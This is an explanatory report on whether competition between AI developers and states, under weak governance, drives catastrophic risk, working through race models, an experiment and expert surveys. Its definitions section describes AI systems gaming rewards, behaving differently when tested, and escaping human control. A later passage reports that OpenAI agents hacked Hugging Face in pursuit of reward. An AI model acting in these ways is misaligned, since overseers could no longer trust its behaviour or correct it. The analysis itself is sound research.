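# Does competition to build AI, under weak governance, drive catastrophic risk as other global crises converge?

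## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI race is a contest in which developers or states gain from reaching a capability in artificial intelligence (AI) before their rivals, which gives them a reason to go faster. Many researchers think such a race is under way and raises the chance of a global disaster. Some participants share this worry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort on pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The signatories include Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI. Both firms are frontier developers, companies that build the most capable AI models of their time. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive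 pressure not to slow down alone.

Behind the worry stands an argument. Different authors stress different parts of it, but in full it makes five claims:

1. Rivals gain from being first.
2. The prospect of that gain makes each of them spend less on safety, or move faster, than they would if they could all decide together.
3. Existing rules do not correct this.
4. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, so haste is dangerous.
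5. Other global crises make a catastrophe likelier, or worse when it comes.

The conclusion that racing leads to disaster needs all of the first four claims. If latecomers did as well as leaders, for example, nobody would have much reason to hurry. The claim about other crises only adds to a danger that the other claims have to establish.

An AI race could lead to catastrophe without every step in the chain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers of a contest between the United States and China: a country's rival may overtake it, the contest may set off a war, and humanity may lose control of the technology. Solving the safety problem would address only the loss of control, because two states could still go to war over AI that does exactly what its makers want.

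The claim about safety spending also covers two different kinds of behaviour. A company can cut its safety budget, or it can keep the budget and hire more safety staff than ever but give them fewer weeks with each new model. Only the budget cut would appear in spending figures.

### What the words mean

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Developers cannot write those goals directly into the system. In reinforcement learning, one of the main training methods, they reward behaviour they like, but the reward is only a stand-in for what they want. Rendall and colleagues explain that capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Trainers can also see what a system does far better than why it does it, so a system with the wrong aims may behave well in training and differently afterwards. Checking for this has become harder lately because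 the most capable models can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The system could do this damage without malice, as a by-product, for instance by consuming resources that people need. Published definitions differ considerably and policymakers have not agreed on one, which makes it easy to raise a false alarm over an incident that falls well short of loss of control.

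Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a global scale, up to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Existential risk covers the most severe outcomes in that range. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but civilisation can eventually recover, and existential when humanity could never regain its potential. They also separate decisive catastrophes, in which one event causes a system to collapse rapidly, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms compound.

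*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a much lower threshold for "catastrophic". Its criteria include more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can do $100 billion of damage. The 272 experts it surveyed in late 2025 gave "competitive dynamics" a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, under this definition, by 2030. In forecasting tournaments, one of which set the threshold at 800 million deaths, estimates of AI catastrophe by the same year ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The two groups may well disagree about AI, but a good part of the gap must come from the definitions.

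Governance is the rules and institutions that steer what developers do, including laws and regulators, courts that award damages, technical standards, and agreements between states. In this argument, governance is weak when a developer can gain from haste while other people suffer the harm. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, and in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) asked why these companies do not compete by cutting back on safety. They thought the most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and customers penalize established industries for safety failures. Grey and Segerie (2025) judged that AI development still lacked these mechanisms.

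A polycrisis is a set of crises in several global systems that worsen one another and do more harm together than they would separately. AI could become part of one through a crisis over Taiwan. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status already raises fears of a war between China and the United States. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to lead to fighting.

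### Driver or amplifier

Whether competition drives catastrophic risk depends on what would happen without it. A driver is a factor whose removal would substantially lower the risk, while an amplifier only worsens a risk that is present anyway. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period if competition continues. If the chance would be 2% without competition, then competition is a driver, because ending it would remove four fifths of the risk. If the chance would still be 9%, competition is an amplifier, and efforts to reduce the risk should first address its other causes.

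This distinction is about the size of the effect, not the mechanism. Competition does not injure anyone on its own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that competitive pressure often works through other factors, such as evaluation, safety margins and the timing of releases, and seldom needs to be counted as a separate starting event. Grey and Segerie accordingly list race dynamics under "risk amplifiers", alongside accidents and corporate indifference. But a factor that works only through others can still be a driver in the sense used here. In the first case above, the race multiplies a 2% danger by five, so ending the race would remove most of the risk, even though the race would add none without an underlying danger.

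"Without the race" is also ambiguous. It could mean a single company with no rivals, or many developers all bound by the same limit. A careless monopolist would end the race but might leave the risk about the same. So how much of the risk is due to competition can depend on which alternative one has in mind. The same test applies to weak governance and to the surrounding crises, either of which might be a driver, an amplifier or neither.

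### Where the argument came from

The argument draws on two older bodies of theory. Scholars of international relations have long studied arms races, in which each state arms because it fears the other and so makes the other more afraid, a pattern they call the security dilemma. Economists have studied patent races, in which firms compete for a prize that goes mostly to whoever finishes first. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, cite classic models from 1979 and 1985 which showed that competition can speed up innovation and push firms to move early, and later work which found that it can also weaken the incentive to innovate. A patent race wastes some effort on duplicated work, but society usually gets the invention sooner. The AI argument describes a race with the same structure, but for a prize that may harm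 people outside the race.

In the 2010s the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues combined these ideas. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) raised the possibility that whoever first built an AI far beyond human ability could gain enough of an advantage to dominate the world. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a formal model in which competing teams skimp on safety to get ahead. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race, as well as an actual race, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely.

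Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, gave the version about companies a year later. Suppose one company cuts its safety work to gain speed. Its rivals now expect to place lower in the race, so they cut theirs too. Everyone ends up in about the same position as before but with riskier products, which none of them wanted. Askell and her colleagues acknowledged the argument's weak point, which is that first-mover advantages do not always exist. Latecomers can free-ride on the leader's research and wait for regulations to settle, and some economists think these benefits often outweigh those of arriving early. Their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios without predicting that they will happen. It adds that the race might have no finish line and be a permanent struggle to stay ahead.

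By 2023 the idea was a standard category in the literature. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists the AI race as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, accidents inside organisations and rogue AI, and applies it to armies as well as companies. Its first corporate example is Microsoft's launch of an AI search engine in February 2023. Much of the earlier writing is reasoning about developers and systems that did not yet exist.

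### The race in December 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now offer the strongest public models. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, come from China and trail by some months. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. *Pacing the Frontier* says those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. That would allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and a small lead might then grow quickly. Two rivalries matter here, one among the companies and one between the United States and China, and they get mixed up. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". It is less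 clear whether both states are racing. President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", while Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

### What could count as evidence

We can test the claim that being first is an advantage by looking at whether early leads in AI have lasted and what latecomers have lost.

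More kinds of evidence support the claim that rivalry erodes safety. Formal models show what follows from their assumptions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, shows that a disaster that would harm every player equally does not affect their decision to wait or deploy. Such models don't establish whether real developers resemble the players, and experiments can provide slightly more direct evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han put 338 people into two-player races. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps, paid more immediately and raised their own risk of a setback. The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose unsafe development, and their general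 attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In further analysis, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development when their opponent had just done so or when they had fallen behind.

That pattern fits the argument but supports it only weakly. It came from exploratory analysis, and every participant was in a race, so there was no comparison group without one. The risk also fell on the player who took it, whereas the argument is about risk that falls on everybody. The conduct of actual companies is better evidence in that the stakes are real, but it is harder to interpret, since a company that releases a model early may have felt rushed or just confident.

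The most useful evidence about rules comes from comparing what developers do before and after a law takes effect, or how AI companies and drug companies behave. The evidence about alignment comes from laboratory tests and incidents. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations that followed as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Such an incident is good evidence that alignment remains unsolved, but it is evidence of harm from the race only if a less hurried developer would have caught the fault.

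Nobody has observed the catastrophe itself, so the only evidence for the final steps, including the effect of other crises, comes from historical analogies and forecasts. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues lowered their 16.6% figure for competitive dynamics to about 7% when they imagined governments and organisations making pragmatic efforts against AI risks, one of the largest drops among the survey's 24 risks. The drop may support better governance, but the experts were told almost nothing about what those efforts would involve, so each could have pictured a different package. The survey's definition of competitive dynamics also already included "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". The answers therefore can't be used as evidence that racing erodes safety, only as estimates of the harm to expect if it does.

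## Why competitors accept more danger than they want

A company that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That gives one company a reason to hurry, but the argument about racing makes a stronger claim, that companies which all fear a disaster, and all understand what causes it, will still run a greater risk of one than any of them would choose. Economists and philosophers have written mathematical models of how this could happen. The models leave out almost everything about real companies, but they show which assumptions the claim depends on.

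### The Armstrong model

Much of the later work builds on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became the 2016 journal article mentioned earlier. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, called capability, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. A safety level of 0.7, for instance, means a 30% chance of disaster.

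A team's payoff depends on how the race ends:

- 1 if its own AI works
- 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it

The letter *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who builds the AI, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity need not mean hatred. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model, gives commercial reasons why a firm's enmity might be low: being first may not be worth much, or a disaster may threaten the wider economy the firm depends on.

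The model also includes a measure of how much skill matters, μ. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Dropping all precautions gains a team at most 1 point, so if μ is 10, skill usually decides the race and dropping precautions helps little. If μ is 0.1, the outcome depends almost entirely on precautions.

Suppose two teams are competing, enmity is 1, μ is 1, and neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. Armstrong and his co-authors thought that AI researchers at the time knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was, which makes the last assumption more plausible. If both teams choose complete safety, each wins half the time and its AI always works, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time and its AI works in 90% of those cases, so its expected payoff rises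 to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The rival has the same reason to cut safety, and once both teams are at 0.9, either can raise its expected payoff again by going down to 0.8.

The teams stop cutting safety at 0.5. A team that went down to 0.4 would again win 59.5% of the time, but its payoff would fall from 0.25 to about 0.24 because its AI would fail more often. Neither team can do better by changing only its own safety level, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 50%, and each team can expect 0.25, half of what each would get with complete safety. Neither team misjudged the danger, and both would gladly have agreed on complete safety, but each would then have had a reason to break the agreement.

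The same reasoning gives a general formula. Suppose *n* teams all have safety level *s*, and one of them makes a small cut of size *x*. Its chance of winning rises by *x*/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now less likely to work, by *x*. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

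### Enmity and knowledge of rivals

In the formula, doubling either enmity or the number of teams halves the level of safety. Increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the chance of disaster in the example from 50% to 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also modelled teams that each know their own capability but not their rivals'. In this case, strong teams take more precautions than weak ones, because they can do so and still have a good chance of winning. With two teams and full enmity, a team's safety level is half its capability.

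If every team's capability is public, the leader only has to worry about the team right behind it. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could overtake it by choosing any level below 0.3. So the leader lowers its safety level to 0.3. The runner-up could then catch up only by dropping all its precautions, and its AI would certainly fail. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

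The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Weight of skill (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, competition is safest when teams know least about capabilities. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take risks, so a reckless winner is likely only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, a strong leader will also take risks if the runner-up is close behind. As skill matters more, it soon becomes very unlikely that every team is weak, but close finishes remain fairly common.

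Basing a policy of secrecy on this would be a mistake. Even in Armstrong's model, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in some cases, as the third row of the table shows. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that public knowledge is generally safer, except when a small advantage is enough to decide the race. Two rivals who can see each other's progress may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are nearly level and cut safety drastically.

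Armstrong's model makes two questionable assumptions. The first is that only the winner's precautions matter. Several companies now have powerful AI systems in use at once, and any of them could cause an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's safety matters relative to the winner's. The second assumption is that teams choose their safety level once and cannot change it. Firms that can adjust their speed during the race may sometimes pause together, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

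### Racing for a prize that is not worth winning

Every team in Armstrong's model still wants to win, but a newer model reaches a stranger result. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at or beyond human level. Each firm splits limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed improves its chance of being first, while investing in safety makes AGI less likely to end in what the paper calls doom but delays its arrival.

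If the industry's total resources stay fixed but are divided among more firms, each firm has more rivals to outrun, so it puts a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

Once the number of firms passes what the paper calls the critical market size, a firm that builds AGI can expect to lose from it rather than gain, but it races anyway. An example with invented figures shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, every firm loses 100 in a disaster, and the chance of a disaster is 20%.

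- If the firm builds AGI first, it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12.
- If a rival builds it first, the firm gets no prize and can expect −20.
- If nobody builds it, the firm gets 0.

Every firm would like the whole industry to stop. But a firm that is sure someone will build AGI would rather build it itself, because winning is worth −12 to the firm and losing is worth −20. With these figures, winning has a negative value once the chance of disaster exceeds about 9%. Safety falls as more firms compete, so a growing industry can push the risk above that level.

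Dziuda explained the logic similarly in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A disaster would hit a firm whether or not it competed, so it may as well compete and hope to win. She and Bueno de Mesquita think this helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind the whole industry. But the same behaviour would also fit an executive who thinks the danger is small and finds the warnings useful.

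The result depends heavily on the belief that AGI is coming anyway. If a firm were large enough to delay AGI substantially by leaving, it could expect something better than −20 from leaving, compared with −12 from staying. A firm that thinks it is more careful than its rivals has an even stronger reason to stay. If its own AGI had only a 10% chance of disaster, it could expect −1 from winning and −20 from losing to a rival. Several firms can each believe they are the most careful, but they can't all be right.

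In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance that AGI ends in disaster unexpectedly reverses at the critical market size. With few firms, extra resources can lower that chance, because firms can then pay for safety as well as speed, and they have a reason to do so since they expect to gain from AGI. With many firms, extra resources raise it. AGI then leaves a firm worse off whoever builds it, and almost all the firm can still gain comes from being the one that does, which probably explains why the extra resources increase speed more than safety.

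This matters for proposals to limit companies' access to computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would expect such limits to make AGI safer in a crowded industry, but if there are only a few firms, the limits could leave each one with too little to spend on safety. Dziuda suggested combining policies that keep the number of competitors small with support for those that remain. A regulator would need to know how many firms is too many in the real AI industry, which the model doesn't establish.

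### Two rivals or many

Models differ on whether more rivals make a race more dangerous. In Armstrong's model they generally do, but a larger field is safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. This is because the best of many teams is unlikely to be a weak one that needs to take risks. With full enmity and μ at 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

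The clearest dissent comes from *Competitive Development of Dangerous Technologies* (2025) by Polborn, who also co-wrote the AGI model. In this paper, each player decides how tightly to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest that follows, but if any player loosens them past a threshold that nobody knows, everyone suffers a catastrophe. One of Polborn's examples is the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

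In this setting, the danger depends only on the most reckless player's choice. A more careful player loses strength without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all players are equally reckless, including those who care much less about winning. Their recklessness depends only on the player who wants the prize most. If a small advantage is likely enough to decide the contest, they drop all restrictions, even when each values the prize far less than it fears the catastrophe.

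A single developer would be safer than two. Two is also worse than any larger number, provided the prize is small compared with the loss, because adding developers then makes each of them more careful. With more developers, one extra step of recklessness is less likely to change who wins. The effect of that step on the chance of winning is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of developers, which is 0.25 for two developers, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten.

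The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the models make different assumptions. In the 2025 model, restrictions use up no resources directly, and one reckless player is as dangerous as ten. In the 2026 model, safety uses up resources, and adding firms splits a fixed pool more ways. AI companies look more like the firms in the 2026 model in at least one respect, because their safety research competes with other work for chips and staff.

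Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that having more companies is worse, but for a different reason. A company that speeds up adds to a danger they all share, but considers only its own share of the possible loss. Gan calls the rest the hazard externality. With more companies, each considers a smaller share and has a stronger reason to go fast. If every newcomer also brings its own danger, individual companies may slow down a little, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

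The models support the claim well that two rivals will be less careful than one developer alone, but they don't show whether adding more rivals makes matters worse. Theory therefore supports the argument about the United States and China better than it supports a proposal to cut the number of AI companies from five to three.

### People in a laboratory race

All of this is deduced from models, and people may not behave like the players in them. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han is one of the few attempts to test whether they do. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and used 338 in their main analysis. Each participant played a company competing against one other for "technological supremacy". Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and every later round, for an average of nine rounds.

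In each round, the two players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. They earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. Whoever had advanced furthest at the end won a much larger prize of 100 units, worth £2. Only a winner risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, with a maximum of 60%, a player who won after choosing Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

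The researchers' formulas show what players who never changed their choice could expect to earn, in units:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 5 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 5 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 5 | 12 |

At the two higher levels of risk, two safe players do far better than two unsafe ones, and a player whose rival always chooses Safe has no reason to switch to Unsafe for good. But a player who expects an unsafe rival does better by being unsafe too. The difficulty is therefore mainly a lack of trust, whereas in Armstrong's game cutting safety benefited a player even against a fully safe opponent. Trust would not remove the difficulty entirely, because a player can choose Unsafe once, gain half a step on a safe rival, and then play Safe to the end and win with hardly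 any risk.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, so the preregistered prediction about the level of risk failed. The prediction about attitude to risk, which the researchers measured by a choice among six gambles, failed too. After seeing the first results, the researchers added a condition with a maximum risk of 10%, and participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than at the higher risks. Participants did respond to danger, but only weakly, even though two players who always chose Unsafe at a maximum risk of 90% could expect to earn about an eighth of what two safe players would.

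The findings most relevant to racing come from the exploratory analysis, which looked for patterns that nobody had predicted. In the simplest version that includes the rival's last move, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one. This is the strongest pattern in the data, but it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057) in another analysis that gave each pair of players its own baseline. Some of the apparent reaction may therefore come from pairs that were reckless throughout.

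The evidence on falling behind is weaker, even though the paper's title comes from it. The finding applies only when both players had just chosen Safe, in which case the player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. The estimate is significant only if the analysis accounts for players' first moves (p = 0.048 with them, p = 0.113 without). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates lean slightly the other way, with those ahead a little more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating any of these patterns as causal, because each choice also depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

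To interpret the results, they built an evolutionary model. Han and various colleagues have used such models since 2020 to study how incentives and regulation affect unsafe AI development. The players belong to a large population and tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own, rather than calculating the best move. Occasionally they try another strategy at random. The new version has four strategies: always play Safe, always play Unsafe, open with Safe and then copy the rival's last move, or open with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. Many of the earlier models left out strategies that copy the rival's last move.

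In the model, when players reliably copy success, always choosing Unsafe wins out at low risk. At middling risk, the best strategy is to open with Unsafe and then copy the opponent. Above a maximum risk of about 60%, players who open with Safe and then copy the opponent take over, and unsafe moves almost disappear. Always choosing Safe never does well, because the half-step trick beats it. The participants, however, chose Unsafe more than half the time even at a maximum risk of 90%. The model fits their choices best when its players experiment more and copy success only slightly more often than chance. That may be a fair description of people playing an unfamiliar game for small sums, but a model with that much noise explains less.

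The experiment is hard to apply to AI companies, partly because a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk. A company that would bear only part of the harm it caused has less reason for caution than these players had, so the experiment might understate the problem. But the loser of the experimental race was safe, so coming second could be a sensible way to avoid danger. Coming second gives no protection against a catastrophe that kills everyone, so people facing a shared danger might also behave quite differently.

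The choice of participants also makes it hard to apply the results to AI companies. They were members of the public with an average age of 28, 44% of them from South Africa, who had two minutes for each decision and could earn a bonus of at most £5. AI companies have boards, lawyers and safety staff, can negotiate with each other, and have reputations to protect. They also have far more at stake, and it isn't obvious whether that makes people more careful or less. The experiment adds fairly modest evidence to the models. It found that some people who aren't especially fond of risk will take a lot of it in a race, and they may do so more readily after seeing a rival do the same.

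### Role-play exercises

Role-play offers richer settings and sometimes better-informed players. In Intelligence Rising, a game about possible AI futures, participants play governments and AI companies making decisions over several imagined years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who had run 43 of these games. It reports that races between the players tended to be destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for reducing catastrophic risks.

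The game is weak evidence that real competition erodes safety. A game's designers decide what players can build and how dangerous it is, so a race that ends badly partly reflects their expectations. The people running the sessions made the observations, and they had no games without rivals for comparison. The players also know that nobody will be hurt, and some have presumably read the arguments about AI races that the game is meant to explore. The game can reveal possibilities that a two-player model leaves out, such as a clash between a company's interests and those of its own government, but it can't show how likely they are.

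## Whether a shared danger makes rivals slow down

An AI disaster, unlike a setback in the laboratory race, could ruin everyone, including the rivals of whoever caused it. Two recent models disagree about whether the prospect of a worse disaster makes competitors more careful. In one, the size of the disaster has no effect on how soon players deploy a dangerous AI, while in the other, a large enough danger gives each firm a selfish reason to slow down.

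### A disaster that drops out of the calculation

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes two players, such as the United States and China, near the end of a race to AGI. Whoever deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Deployment costs the leader *I*. With probability π the AGI is safe and produces a prize worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player *D*. The two can expect:

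- leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A player deploys as soon as leading has a higher payoff than following. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same either way, so it cancels out. If the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), a player deploys once the prize exceeds *I*/π, however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose, with invented figures, that deploying an AGI reduces a player's payoff by 8, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster reduces every player's payoff by 500. Players then deploy once the prize is worth more than 10. If it is worth 50, the leader's expected payoff is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 500 − 8 = −68 and the follower's is −0.2 × 500 = −100, so each would rather lead. The leader's expected payoff is positive only if the prize exceeds 135. The paper calls the range between 10 and 135 the "suicide region", because players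 there deploy an AGI that they expect to leave them worse off. If a disaster reduced payoffs by 5,000 instead, the top of the range would rise to 1,260 and the bottom would stay at 10.

A "warning shot", a limited disaster that convinces everyone the danger is real, would therefore not slow the race by itself. Slowing it would require changing the difference in payoff between leading and following. One option is a penalty that only the leader pays if its AGI is unsafe. By the paper's calculation, a penalty of 2*D* would make the leader wait until the expected benefit at least equaled the expected harm to both players. Since nobody could collect a fine after a global catastrophe, the leader would have to deposit the money beforehand, and by the paper's own account no company or state could afford the full amount. The other option is to share the prize. In the example, the follower would need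 to receive about 48% of it.

### What a player can change by waiting

The cancellation works only if following is exactly as dangerous as leading. As in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a player that thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has an extra reason to be first, and here a worse disaster strengthens that reason. In the example, a player that put its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70% would deploy even a worthless AGI. If it reversed those estimates, it would let the rival go first unless the prize exceeded about 83, and a worse disaster would raise that threshold.

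The model also leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys yet, in which case there is no immediate danger and safety research can continue. The paper makes the same point about nuclear weapons. A state that holds its fire can expect to survive if its enemy does too, so the prospect of a worse war makes a first strike less attractive. The paper treats AGI differently because it assumes that the race is already under way and the rival will press ahead regardless. Danger can therefore deter a player only if holding back can make a disaster less likely, either directly or by leading the rival to hold back too.

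*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing, which it treats as safe, and racing towards superintelligence, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both race if the loss from a catastrophe is small compared with the prize, but if the loss is large enough, pausing serves each state's own interest. In between, each state may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to pause, or the leading state may pause while the weaker one races to overtake it.

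Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more likely to pause because people increasingly see superintelligence as dangerous. Their evidence includes open letters and opinion polls, but these are a weak guide to how a government would weigh the danger against the risk of losing to a rival. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. This affiliation is a reason to look carefully at their choice of figures, though it doesn't affect the mathematics.

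### When pacing pays

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, works out in more detail how two firms might restrain each other. Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing as fast as possible). Its capability is the total progress it has made. Safety work advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than racing, and determines the highest safe level of capability, called the safety threshold.

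There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, λ, is the rate at which this happens. It generally rises as the more capable firm moves further above the threshold, but the algebra is simplest if the hazard is constant above it.

A firm's profits grow at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrink at rate β when its rival's does. By assumption, α is larger than β, so both firms profit if they advance together. To see when they would do better by pacing, suppose both start at the threshold.

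If they pace, they advance at speed *g*, their profits grow at a rate *g*(α − β), and they face no danger. If they race, their profits grow faster, at a rate α − β, but they face the hazard λ from then on. A stream of income that starts at 1, grows at a rate *k* and loses value at a discount rate *r* is worth 1/(*r* − *k*) today. A constant hazard reduces the value of future income in the same way as a higher discount rate. So the two courses are worth:

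- pacing: 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))
- racing: 1 / (*r* + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much when the number it divides by is no larger, which means

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth in profits that the firms give up by pacing. With α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = ½, they give up 0.5. If the hazard is 0.9, pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.40 and racing is worth 1/2.9 ≈ 0.34, so both firms would be better off pacing.

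They might still race. The calculation compares two outcomes for the pair, but each firm controls only its own speed. Suppose a firm that is slightly ahead slows to the speed of safety work while its rival keeps racing. The firm now gives up (1 − *g*)α, which is 1 in the example, because its rival no longer slows down in return. Avoiding a hazard of 0.9 isn't worth that much. This gives three regions:

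| Hazard | In the example | What can last as an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff equals the break-even point for the pair, although the two have different meanings. A firm that switches from pacing to racing takes the lead, so it earns at least as much as it would if both raced. So if the pair would earn more by racing than by pacing, neither firm will keep pacing. The upper cutoff has no such link to what is best for the pair. Between the cutoffs, two firms that would both prefer to pace can be stuck in a race because each expects the other to keep racing.

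Some executives describe their position in similar terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Such statements don't commit the executives to anything, so they are only mild evidence that the companies are in the middle region.

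Under "pacing only", two firms racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, but they may still race on if their capabilities are already far above the threshold, because waiting for safety work to catch up would mean giving up too much growth. Faster safety work makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less growth. If *g* in the example rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a hazard of 0.9 would rule out endless racing.

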